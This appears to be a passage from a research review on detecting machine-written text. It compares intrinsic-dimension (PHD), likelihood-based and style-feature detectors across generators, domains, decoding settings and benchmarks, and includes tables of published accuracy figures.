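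Even with these precautions, a small error in the slope produces a much larger error in the dimension. A slope of 0.889 gives a dimension of 9, and a slope of 0.875 gives 8. As the subset grows from 40 tokens to 300, the tree becomes 6.00 times as long in the first case and 5.83 times as long in the second, a difference of less than 3%. A small error in the slope k changes the dimension d by about d² times as much. An error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by about 0.8 when the dimension is 9, but only by 0.04 when it is 2.

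The growth formula describes the limit as the number of points tends to infinity, but texts are short. Halving each axis of a nine-dimensional cube produces 512 cells, which is more than the number of tokens in most of the texts researchers test, so a text cannot come close to filling such a space. Its tokens are also not independent draws. It is therefore safer to treat PHD as a description of how the tree grows over the available range of sample sizes than as a literal count of degrees of freedom. PHD could still separate human from machine text when read this way.

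### Other estimators

Most alternatives to PHD use only each point's nearest neighbours. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) uses the fact that the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r^d. TwoNN uses the ratio between the distances to a point's second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, this ratio is at most t with probability 1 − t^(−d), so its median is 2^(1/d), which is 1.08 for nine dimensions and 1.09 for eight.

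Tulchinskii and colleagues applied several estimators to the same human texts and got quite different averages. The table gives each average with its spread.

| Estimator | Wikipedia articles | Reddit fiction | Stack Exchange answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 5.85 ± 1.08 | 5.70 ± 1.72 | 5.95 ± 1.19 |
| PHD | 9.49 ± 1.01 | 9.21 ± 1.29 | 9.59 ± 1.29 |
| MLE | 11.83 ± 0.77 | 11.55 ± 1.20 | 12.13 ± 1.00 |

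Another neighbour-based method, MADA, gave a useless estimate of 366 ± 1,410 for the Wikipedia articles. PHD was the only one of four leading estimators that tolerated noise on artificial data with a known dimension, which is one reason to prefer it. The estimators largely agree on which texts have higher and lower dimensions. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2026) compared four of them and found correlations above 0.45 for every pair, with PHD correlating best with the rest.

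### The original detection results

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested PHD on text from GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003). In the main tests, each model continued two sentences from a Wikipedia article. Human text had an average PHD between 9 and 10, while text from each model averaged about 8.

The two groups overlapped considerably, because individual texts typically differed from their group's average by 1 or more. Tulchinskii and colleagues reported an average gap of about 1.5 across languages. If both groups followed normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1.2, that gap would give an AUROC of 0.81. In *Short-PHD*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2025) recomputed PHD for the same collection with a different encoder, LLaMA-3-8B, and got AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.85 on the Wikipedia texts.

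At a 1% false positive rate, the detection rates were low but compared well with those of other detectors available at the time.

| Detector | GPT-2 | OPT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHD | 25% | 28% | 40% |
| MLE dimension | 24% | 27% | 47% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 22% | 11% | 30% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| DetectGPT, scoring with GPT-2 | 70% | 14% | 0% |

DetectGPT was by far the best detector when its scoring model was also the generator, but it detected none of the texts from GPT-3.5. PHD never came near DetectGPT's 70% detection rate on GPT-2, but it worked on all three generators and did best on the newest. It was also robust to paraphrasing by a model called DIPPER. After DIPPER rewrote the GPT-2 texts, DetectGPT's rate fell from 70% to 5%, while PHD's rose slightly, from 25% to 28%.

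Tulchinskii and colleagues also tested PHD on ChatGPT's Wikipedia-style writing in ten languages. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Chinese to 0.83 for Spanish and Italian. The dimension of human writing also varied by language. It was around 9 for most European languages, 10 for Spanish and Italian, and 7 for Chinese and Japanese. A threshold suitable for Spanish would flag nearly all Chinese text as AI-generated, so the dimension of human writing is at best constant within each language.

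The detector also wrongly flagged non-native writers of English more often than native writers, though the gap was smaller than for rival detectors. With a threshold chosen on Wikipedia introductions, it flagged 26% of non-native speakers' essays for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 58% and GPTZero 52%. All three flagged under 1% of essays by native speakers. When GPT-4 polished the TOEFL essays, PHD's rate fell to 7.7%, so editing by a newer language model made the detector more likely to classify them as human.

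### Stability and accuracy

To test generalisation, Tulchinskii and colleagues compared a PHD threshold with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base detector. They trained both on one generator or domain and tested them on another, with equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Test | PHD accuracy | Fine-tuned RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same generator and domain as in training | 0.76–0.84 | 0.99–1.00 |
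| New generator, same domain | 0.76–0.84 | 0.93–0.99 |
| New domain, same generator | 0.77–0.86 | 0.39–0.69 |

PHD's accuracy changed little when it was trained on a different generator. On GPT-3.5 text, it was 0.843 after training on GPT-3.5 and 0.832 after training on GPT-2. With a single feature, training mostly sets a threshold. The stable accuracy shows that the three generators' texts had similar dimensions, so a threshold chosen for one suited the others. That threshold would not suit a generator whose texts had a different average dimension, and tests on three models from the same few years cannot rule out such a generator.

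RoBERTa lost more accuracy than PHD when the generator changed, and Tulchinskii and colleagues infer that PHD should cope better with entirely new models. That inference is weak, because a detector's accuracy can be stable if it makes a similar number of mistakes on every generator. RoBERTa's worst accuracy on a new generator was 0.933, so it misclassified about 7% of texts. PHD's best accuracy in the same experiment was 0.843, an error rate of about 16%.

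PHD's stability helped much more when the domain changed. The RoBERTa detector trained on Reddit answers scored 0.39 on Wikipedia text, which is worse than guessing, whereas PHD scored 0.86. A RoBERTa detector trained on encyclopaedia articles would still have been better for checking other encyclopaedia articles, even from an unfamiliar generator, but PHD would have been safer for texts of unknown origin and genre.

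Text length may explain part of the gap in these results. According to Wei and colleagues, the human Wikipedia texts in this collection averaged about 460 tokens, while the machine texts averaged between 165 and 272, depending on the generator. Length cannot explain the whole gap, because PHD still had an AUROC of 0.81 on Reddit, where the human texts were shorter, averaging 153 tokens compared with 276 for GPT-3.5.

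### Short texts

Length has a larger effect on how much the estimates vary. In a short text, all the subsets come from the same few points. If several of those points lie close together, one of the tree lengths comes out too small, and there are no other points to average out the error. Because the estimate is so sensitive to the slope, this can produce implausible values. A two-sentence passage by GPT-3.5 had a PHD of 31, and a one-sentence human description of a road had one of 5.6.

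This variation affects detection differently depending on whether the short texts are human or machine-written. On Wikipedia, Wei and colleagues found a mean of 10.70 and a standard deviation of 1.01 for human texts. Under a normal approximation, 5% of these fall below 9.04. GPT-3.5's texts had a mean of 8.93, so a threshold of 9.04 should catch about 53% of them, and the measured rate was 55%. On Reddit, the human texts were short, with a mean of 10.17 and a standard deviation of 1.49, which lowers the threshold to 7.72. The machine texts averaged 8.84 and varied little, so the same calculation predicts a detection rate of only 8%, and the measured rate was 9%. The AUROCs for Wikipedia and Reddit, 0.85 and 0.81, barely reflect this difference.

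Short-PHD tries to fix the problem by making the text longer. Wei and colleagues put an unrelated passage in front of the text and compute the PHD of the combination. They do this with twelve different passages, all tips on spotting AI-generated text, and average the results. They hoped the extra tokens would steady the estimate without changing the gap between human and machine text. On Reddit, the gap shrank from 1.33 to 1.03, but the standard deviation of the human texts fell much more, from 1.49 to 0.79, and the detection rate rose from 9% to 33%. The detection rate hardly changed on GPT-3.5's Wikipedia texts, where the human texts were already long.

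Wei and colleagues then cut texts from five generators to 50 tokens. Plain PHD had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.66, and the insertions raised the average by nearly 0.17. The plain scores are poor, but they were above the chance level of 0.5 for all five generators, while perplexity fell below it for some. On ELI5 answers, the AUROC of perplexity under LLaMA-3-8B ranged from 0.37 for OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned version of OPT, to 0.73 for GPT-4o.

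### What else changes the dimension

Pedashenko and colleagues studied how PHD varies with the properties of a text, using a large collection of human and machine writing made for a detection competition. They excluded texts with unstable or extreme PHD estimates, and all texts under 150 tokens, because estimates become stable only above about that length. This left 172,750 texts.

Average PHD varied widely by genre. It was about 7.5 to 8 for scientific and medical writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopaedia articles, and 9 to 10.5 for essays, forum posts and fiction. The range from science to fiction is wider than the gap of 1.5 that Tulchinskii and colleagues reported between human and machine text. The comparison is rough because the genre averages come from Gemma-2-2B embeddings, while the gap comes from RoBERTa embeddings. Still, a threshold that separates human from generated encyclopaedia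 articles could easily flag most human-written medical abstracts as generated.

This contradicts the earlier finding that dimension is stable across genres. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared only Wikipedia, Reddit fiction and Stack Exchange, with no scientific writing. That explains only part of the disagreement, because fiction had the lowest average dimension of their three genres but the highest in the later study. The change of encoder does not obviously explain the rest, because Pedashenko and colleagues found nearly the same order of genres with Gemma, Qwen and RoBERTa.

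Much of the variation seems to come from vocabulary. Pedashenko and colleagues measured the share of distinct words within a sliding window, counting different forms of a word as one. This share correlated with PHD at 0.47 for Gemma and 0.71 for RoBERTa, the encoder in the original English detector. For RoBERTa, vocabulary variety alone therefore accounts for about half the variation in PHD. Repeating words from one sentence to the next was associated with a lower PHD, and sentence structure had little effect.

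The spanning tree may explain this, because embeddings of the same word tend to lie close together and each repetition therefore adds only a short link. A larger subset contains more repetitions, which would slow the growth of the tree and lower the slope. If that is the main mechanism, generated text scored low in 2023 largely because the generators repeated themselves, and text from a generator with a richer vocabulary would lack the low score that the detector relies on.

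It would also help explain the false accusations against non-native writers. Pedashenko and colleagues took 189 texts, each with versions for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers of English. The average PHD was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones. Humans wrote all the versions, but the simpler language lowered the estimate by twice the original gap between human and machine text.

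PHD also depends on the encoder. One set of texts had a median PHD of 8.11 with Qwen, 8.69 with Gemma and 9.11 with RoBERTa. Within the Qwen3 family, the median rose from 9.4 for the smallest model to 10.4 for the largest, although it did not rise with every increase in model size. A threshold is therefore valid only for the encoder used to set it.

The same edit can even raise the measured dimension with one encoder and lower it with another. When Pedashenko and colleagues replaced a fifth of the letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets, the median fell from 9.11 to 7.91 with RoBERTa but rose from 8.69 to 9.47 with Gemma. The edit would therefore make a text score as more machine-written with one detector and more human with the other. Shuffling the letters inside each word raised Gemma's median to 11.17 and left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

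Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, also found that dimension depends on the kind of writing, but they measured it across texts, whereas PHD describes the cloud of tokens inside one text. They represented each excerpt of up to 100 tokens by the embedding of its last token, found its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 other excerpts, and estimated the dimension of that neighbourhood.

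They tried to predict this local dimension from 46 simple properties of the excerpt, such as sentence length, parts of speech and word frequency. In the middle layers of three language models, these properties explained 44% to 55% of the variation. Sentence structure helped predict it, unlike in the work on PHD, but the two results need not conflict because the measurements are so different. Both results make it less plausible that an embedding-based dimension captures something about human authorship independent of style.

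### Dimension and cross entropy

Dimension might still be useful alongside likelihood scores if it measures something they do not. Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between PHD and cross entropy after controlling for text length, except among texts with very low dimension.

They also give a mathematical argument that neither entropy nor intrinsic dimension determines the other. A language model turns an embedding h into token scores by multiplying it by a fixed matrix U. Multiplying every embedding in a text by the same number α scales every edge of the tree by the same factor, so the slope and the dimension stay the same. The token scores become αUh, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by α. The model's predictions become almost uniform when α is near zero and almost certain when α is large, so entropy can take nearly any value while the dimension stays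 fixed.

Pedashenko and colleagues acknowledge that a trained network does not rescale its embeddings freely, so the argument does not rule out a correlation between intrinsic dimension and perplexity in practice. Domenichelli and colleagues found that their local dimension correlated moderately with perplexity in the middle layers of Pythia (0.37) and Qwen (0.49), but the correlation was only 0.16 for Apertus.

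A low correlation between cross entropy and intrinsic dimension across a mixed collection also doesn't guarantee that the two features fail on different generators. Raising the temperature increases the cross entropy of a model's text and tends to increase its dimension, so a detector that combined them could get misleading values from both at once.

### Temperature and newer generators

Tulchinskii and colleagues report that text generated at high temperature has a higher average PHD than human text. They say the detector would need recalibrating for such generators, but moving the threshold would not be enough, because the detector relies on generated text having a lower PHD than human text.

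How quickly the dimension rises with temperature depends on the model. Pedashenko and colleagues generated 10,000 texts each with the base and chat-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. The base model's PHD rose steeply up to a temperature of 0.8 and then levelled off, while the chat-tuned model's rose slowly and almost linearly. This is probably because the base model gets stuck in loops at low temperatures. When asked for a plot summary at temperature 0.2, it wrote "Do not use auguries" over and over, while the chat-tuned model wrote a coherent summary.

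*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different quantity, the dimension of a cloud of many variations on one text. Between temperatures of 0.6 and 1.4, the estimates ranged from 10 to 21 for Mistral-7B and from 4 to 32 for Llama-3.2-1B, so no single correction for temperature would suit both models.

It is less clear whether the gap has closed for newer generators at ordinary settings. Pedashenko and colleagues write that it diminishes for newer models, but they cite a 2024 paper by Kuznetsov and colleagues rather than measuring it themselves. Pedashenko and colleagues' appendices compare the sentence structure of human writing with that of text from a dozen model families, but do not compare PHD. Wei and colleagues found no such decline between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. At 50 tokens, Short-PHD had AUROCs of 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and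 0.79 for GPT-4o on how-to articles, and 0.87 and 0.86 on ELI5 answers.

A small experiment by Pedashenko and colleagues suggests that the prompt may affect a text's dimension as much as the model does. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, rewrite 40 human texts in eleven styles they had linked to high or low dimension. The originals had an average PHD of 8.04. The rewrites averaged 7.64 in a detached, analytical style and 9.57 in a style with concrete characters and more plot. Under a normal approximation, a detector that treats low dimension as a sign of machine text would have an AUROC of about 0.64 for the analytical rewrites and 0.08 for the narrative ones. Human stories would also score higher than the originals, so machine text might still have the lower dimension when compared with human text in the same style. But a detector given an anonymous text has no human version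 in that style to compare it with.

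## Tests on generators the detector was not built for

The inventors of a detector choose which generators to test it on. Benchmarks by other researchers test many detectors on the same texts, which the inventors did not choose, so they are better evidence of whether a feature generalises. In these benchmarks, likelihood-based scores have failed almost completely on some generators but have generalised to unfamiliar models better than several trained classifiers.

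### Eleven models and four decoding settings

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, the largest benchmark of its time. They collected about 2,000 human documents in each of eight genres, including news, recipes, poetry and film reviews, and had eleven models write a counterpart to each document from its title. Every model wrote one version with greedy decoding and one with plain sampling. The open models wrote two more with a repetition penalty, which the commercial services did not offer in the same form. They then ran twelve detectors as supplied, without retraining any or changing the scoring models. Each detector had a single threshold, at which it flagged 5% of the human texts.

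The table gives the percentage of each model's texts that three of the detectors each caught. The RoBERTa classifier is an older fine-tuned detector whose machine-written training texts all came from GPT-2. The last two columns give the texts' mean perplexity under two scoring models.

| Writer | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | RoBERTa | Perplexity, GPT-2 XL | Perplexity, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
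| Human | – | – | – | 21.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.9 | 72.1 | 96.3 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| GPT-3 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 72.4 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| ChatGPT | 99.6 | 96.1 | 53.7 | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.9 | 73.9 | 33.8 | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Cohere, base | 94.8 | 84.7 | 37.3 | 23.7 | 5.7 |
| Cohere, chat | 95.4 | 85.1 | 56.6 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 62.3 | 58.2 | 47.6 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 91.7 | 81.3 | 60.5 | 10.3 | 4.3 |
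| MPT-30B, base | 45.2 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 66.9 | 14.0 |
| MPT-30B, chat | 70.8 | 57.1 | 41.6 | 56.3 | 7.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 97.6 | 94.0 | 56.7 | 9.8 | 3.3 |

Binoculars detected 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts but only 62.3% of base Mistral's and 45.2% of base MPT's. Chat tuning accounts for part of the difference. The detection rate was 29 percentage points higher for Mistral's chat version than for its base version, and 26 points higher for MPT's, but almost the same for Cohere's two models.

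Decoding probably explains much of the rest. Half the texts from GPT-2, Mistral, MPT and Llama 2 were generated with the repetition penalty, but none of those from ChatGPT, GPT-4 or Cohere were, so comparing ChatGPT with Mistral changes both the model and the decoding. A detector that caught every ordinary text and missed every penalised one would score 50% on a model with this split, not far from Binoculars' results on the two open base models. Dugan and colleagues found that the penalty lowered detection by up to 38 points. The drop is not always large, however. Binoculars caught 97.6% of Llama 2's texts, so it must have caught at least 95% of the penalised ones.

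The perplexities are also averages over decoding settings, and a few garbled passages can raise such an average greatly, so MPT's 66.9 is a poor guide to its typical text. Texts from Cohere's base model had a higher mean perplexity than human writing under GPT-2 XL, but a much lower one under LLaMA-7B. A threshold on average perplexity could therefore classify the same texts as human or machine-written, depending on the scoring model. Base MPT's mean was above the human mean under both scoring models.

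Dugan and colleagues nevertheless praised the "impressive cross-model generalization" of likelihood-based detectors. RoBERTa, which was trained on GPT-2's texts, detected 96.3% of them but 33.8% of GPT-4's, and it averaged 51% over the ten models it had not trained on. Binoculars, a likelihood-based detector, beat RoBERTa on nine of the eleven models, losing only on GPT-2 and base MPT.

The likelihood scores also had trouble with an unusual way of choosing tokens, while a trained classifier had trouble with a newer model. On news articles, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which use likelihood scores, both caught every GPT-4 text written with greedy decoding. They did worst on text sampled with the penalty, where Binoculars caught 0.1% of Mistral's texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught none of MPT's. A smaller RoBERTa classifier, also trained on GPT-2, did worst on ordinary sampled text from GPT-4,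 catching 6.7% of it.

The domain of a text could matter as much as the model that generated it. RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphrasing model to make it resist rewording. At the same threshold, it caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles and 0.4% of its film reviews.

### Style features

Style features measure how a text is written and don't rely on a language model's predictions. Common ones are word variety (often the number of distinct words divided by the total), the density of commas and other punctuation, the average and spread of sentence length, and readability scores based on word and sentence length. Researchers usually compute dozens of these and train a classifier to weight them. Because the weights are learned, the detector can still fit the quirks of its training set even though the features are hand-crafted.

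Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, compared style features with other approaches on two collections of questions and answers. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's, and ELI5 pairs Reddit answers with Mistral-7B-Instruct's. Baidya and colleagues matched the human and machine answers for length to within 20%, because otherwise a classifier could do well just by counting words. They then trained each detector on one collection and tested it on both.

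The first detector in the table is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The second, XGBoost, adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. All figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | HC3, trained on HC3 | ELI5, trained on ELI5 | ELI5, trained on HC3 | HC3, trained on ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 style features | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
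| XGBoost, over 60 features | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | >0.99 | >0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 Small, untrained | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The random forest lost most of its ability to rank texts when moved from ELI5 to HC3. The larger feature set lost less of this ability, which Baidya and colleagues attribute to a measure of how much perplexity varies between sentences. Machine text tends to be more evenly predictable than human text, which mixes predictable and surprising sentences.

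The bottom row is a bigger problem for style features. The 60-feature classifier was almost perfect on the dataset it was trained on. When it was tested on other data, perplexity under the smallest GPT-2 model, with no further training, did as well on HC3 and better on ELI5. This happened even though the classifier's inputs included average sentence perplexity under the same GPT-2 model.

Baidya and colleagues use "polarity inversion" to describe their finding that machine text had lower perplexity than human text, so a detector that treats high perplexity as the sign of a machine gets its labels backwards. Lower perplexity for machine text is the usual pattern, and it held for both generators, although the term is easy to misread as a change of direction between them. Under GPT-2 Small, the median perplexity was 44 for human answers and 11 for ChatGPT's on HC3, and 40 for human answers and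 18 for Mistral's on ELI5.

HC3 and ELI5 differ in both the generator and the source of the text, but about 69% of the question-and-answer pairs in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. Topic and genre therefore cannot easily explain the whole drop. The switch from ChatGPT to Mistral and differences in how the two collections were prepared may each explain some of it.

AUROC also doesn't show whether the threshold set in training still works. With that threshold, RoBERTa was only 80% accurate on ELI5, despite an AUROC of 0.97. It gave nearly all machine answers a score close to 1, so almost all its errors must have been false positives, affecting about 40% of the human answers. XGBoost was 73% accurate, and its average scores suggest that it misclassified few human answers but missed about half of the machine answers. RoBERTa needed only a new threshold, but XGBoost's scores had also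 become worse at separating human from machine answers.

Baidya and colleagues ran one test that changed the generator and kept the questions the same, but they report it only for learned detectors. They took encoders fine-tuned on HC3 and gave them answers from five open models that the encoders had not seen, the largest with 13 billion parameters. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 on questions from HC3. DeBERTa's was between 0.50 and 0.61 on questions from ELI5, whichever model wrote the answers. The new source of text therefore hurt detection far more than the new generators, which had little effect. These results do not show whether detectors based on style features would have done as well on the new generators.

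### What the classifiers learn from style

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined how style-based detectors work. They computed 38 features, kept the 30 most useful for each of two competition datasets, and trained four kinds of classifier. The human texts in one dataset, PAN, come largely from old fiction and from writers who were disguising their style. The other dataset, COLING, has ordinary writing from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers.

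Pudasaini and colleagues' main measure is F1, which combines the share of machine-written texts a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are machine-written. The best classifier reached 0.97 on PAN. The F1 of classifiers trained on PAN fell to between 0.67 and 0.77 on COLING, which the researchers take as evidence of poor generalisation.

That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the features largely failed on COLING even when the classifier was trained on it. Of the 10,000 COLING texts used for error analysis, 6,280 were machine-written, and at that ratio a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.77. A support vector machine trained on PAN scored 0.766 on COLING, and one trained on COLING itself scored 0.768, so neither did better than flagging every text. The best COLING classifier, with an F1 of 0.80, wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts.

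Pudasaini and colleagues examined the classifiers with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The PAN classifiers relied most on the diversity of parts of speech, and the COLING ones on how well a text compresses and on the number of paragraphs, which is a matter of formatting. The median was one paragraph for both the machine texts that the COLING classifier correctly flagged and the human texts it wrongly flagged, compared with 17 for the human texts it correctly classified as human.

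Pudasaini and colleagues define their part-of-speech feature as the entropy of a text's part-of-speech tags, which cannot exceed about 5.6 bits even with 50 different tags. Its average for human texts is a plausible 2.3 in PAN but 12.0 in COLING, far above that limit. The COLING figure looks more like a count of distinct tags. If the calculation differed between the datasets, the PAN classifiers' most important feature would have been meaningless on COLING, and part of the apparent failure to generalise would be a measurement error.

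The averages for other features are more informative because they show which differences between human and machine writing keep the same direction across collections. Each cell gives the human average, then the machine average. Ghostbuster is a third collection, made up of essays, news and creative writing, that was not used in training.

| Feature | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
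| Flesch reading ease | 64 / 43 | 78 / 72 | 82 / 70 |
| Variation in sentence length | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |
| Distinct words ÷ all words | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
| Modal verbs ÷ all words | 0.015 / 0.009 | 0.012 / 0.014 | 0.012 / 0.011 |

Human writing was easier to read than machine writing in all three collections, and its sentences varied more in length. The differences in word variety, discourse markers such as "however", and modal verbs such as "might" reversed between PAN and COLING. A classifier that learned from PAN to treat few modal verbs as a sign of machine writing would have been wrong on COLING. The size of the stable differences varied widely between collections, so a threshold set on one would not carry over to another. The gap in reading ease, for example, was 21 points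 on PAN and 6 on COLING.

On Ghostbuster, the best single classifier trained on PAN had an average F1 of 0.64, and combining all four classifiers raised that to 0.95. All four use the same features, so the features must still have contained useful information that the single classifier used poorly.

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested newer generators, using 761 texts from GPT-5.2, 1,049 from DeepSeek V3.2 and 228 from Gemini 3 Pro. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of the GPT-5.2 texts but under 1% of the others. The best COLING classifier missed about 3% of the texts from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek and 18% of those from Gemini. The low miss rates are hard to trust because the test included no human texts, and a detector that flags three-quarters of human writing will miss few machine texts from any source. The uneven results are still evidence that a feature set can work better on one new model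 than on another, and the hardest model to detect differed between the two classifiers.

### Token probabilities against style and against encoders

*Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) directly compares stylistic features, token probabilities and a fine-tuned encoder under domain shift. It replicates a detector from a 2023 competition that used legal documents, tweets and Wikipedia articles for training, and news and reviews for testing. Only the domain changed between training and testing, because the same six generators supplied both sets.

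On English texts, a small network using token-probability features scored an F1 of 0.887. This F1 is the average of the scores for human and machine texts, so guessing gives about 0.5. The fine-tuned encoder scored 0.564, and combining the two gave 0.810, worse than the network alone. A random forest using only style features scored between 0.41 and 0.43, worse than guessing. Adding 26 more style features to the probability-based detector changed its score no more than changing the random seed did.

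The network reads its features token by token, so part of its success may come from patterns that a single average would lose. The generators are also old, and the most capable is OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Even so, the gap between 0.887 and 0.564 is large, and it conflicts with Baidya and colleagues' result, where the encoder transferred best.

The size of the domain change may explain the conflict. HC3 and ELI5 draw on the same forum, whereas tweets and news reports have little in common. Tulchinskii and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa more accurate than PHD on new generators but less accurate on new domains. Encoders seem to work better than simple probability features when the new text is close to their training data, and worse when it is very different.

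### Likelihood scores on later models

After RAID, researchers tested the same likelihood scores on a wider range of models. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, had seven small open models rephrase 87,500 human texts in seven styles, from scientific abstracts to product reviews. To summarise the results more fairly than AUROC, they devised a weighted average of the detection rate. The weight halves with every five points of false positive rate, so performance at low false positive rates counts most. On this measure, a useless likelihood score gets about 0.07 and a perfect one gets 1.

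| Rephrasing model | Log-likelihood, AUROC | Binoculars, AUROC | Binoculars, weighted | Fast-DetectGPT, AUROC | Fast-DetectGPT, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

None of these scores reversed direction, which supports the claim that they generalise. But Binoculars lost half its weighted score between Llama and Qwen, although its AUROC fell by only 0.10. Fast-DetectGPT barely changed between the same two models. A generator that is hard for one likelihood score may therefore be easy for another with a similar design.

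Ayoobi and colleagues also found the best threshold for each writing style and recorded the false positive rate at that threshold. For Binoculars, that rate had a standard deviation of 9 to 12 percentage points across the seven styles, depending on the model. Even with the same generator, no single operating point suited every style.

Small updates to a model seem to do little harm to detection. *WaveDetect* (2026) includes results from EvoBench, a benchmark with successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Averaged over versions, the AUROC of Binoculars was between 0.80 and 0.84 for all four families. The largest change between versions was 0.009 for GPT-4 and 0.080 for Gemini. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT was lower, between 0.74 and 0.80, and varied a little more between versions.

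*On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection* (David, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, concludes that zero-shot detection fails on newer models. It compared Binoculars with fine-tuned classifiers on text from several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, mostly by the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. The fine-tuned classifiers detected text from the models they had trained on, but they transferred unevenly. A classifier trained on one generation could detect text from another even when a classifier trained on the second failed to detect text from the first.

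These two results may be compatible, because a score can be stable across versions and still be too weak to use on any of them. David warns that a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost nothing at a low false positive rate. If human and machine scores follow normal curves with equal spread, an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.84 corresponds to a detection rate of 13% to 18% at a 1% false positive rate. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li also found poor detection at fixed false positive rates for a group of detectors that included Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and PHD. They tested unfamiliar models and domains together and varied the prompts to help the text evade detection, so their result does not show how much of the poor detection was due to the generator.

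### Twenty-three versions in three years

In the most recent test, Nakajima and Mizuno's *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba each rewrote the same 4,000 abstracts, which a scientific journal had published before ChatGPT existed. The versions run from June 2023 to August 2026. Because the topics and genre are the same for all of them, this test changes less besides the model than the earlier tests do.

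Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two older trained detectors each missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version, at a threshold that flagged 1% of human abstracts. They also ranked the texts only modestly better than chance, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem. Because they failed on the 2023 models too, the task is a more likely cause than a weakness of likelihood scores on new models. A rewritten abstract keeps the content of the human original and probably some of its wording, and scientific prose is formulaic whoever writes it. Rewriting cannot fully explain the failures, though, since Binoculars did much better on the rephrased texts of Ayoobi and colleagues, which came from small models and covered many genres.

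Nakajima and Mizuno then trained their own detectors on the rewrites. A detector trained on the same model version it was judging typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. A detector trained only on the same company's earlier versions still caught more than 85% in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two, it caught 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta.

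A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, and in the other direction, detectors trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. But a detector trained on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model from a different company. Models released at about the same time often resembled each other more than they resembled their own successors.

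Nakajima and Mizuno measured how much word frequencies differed between each pair of versions, and detection tended to transfer worse between pairs that differed more (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their companies' earlier versions. Detection also collapsed when the detector used only word frequencies, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

Baidya and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship, using distances between models in DeBERTa's embeddings, and found none. If anything, the models closest to ChatGPT caused the larger drops in AUROC. But the experiment covered only five models and the largest drop was under 0.09, so there was little loss of performance for any distance measure to predict.

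### Separating generator, decoding and domain

Decoding has the best-documented effect on likelihood scores. Changing the model matters too, but most of the large differences in RAID are between base and chat-tuned models or come from texts generated with a repetition penalty. No test here shows Binoculars getting steadily worse with each new model release when the task and decoding stay the same, though David's finding comes closest.

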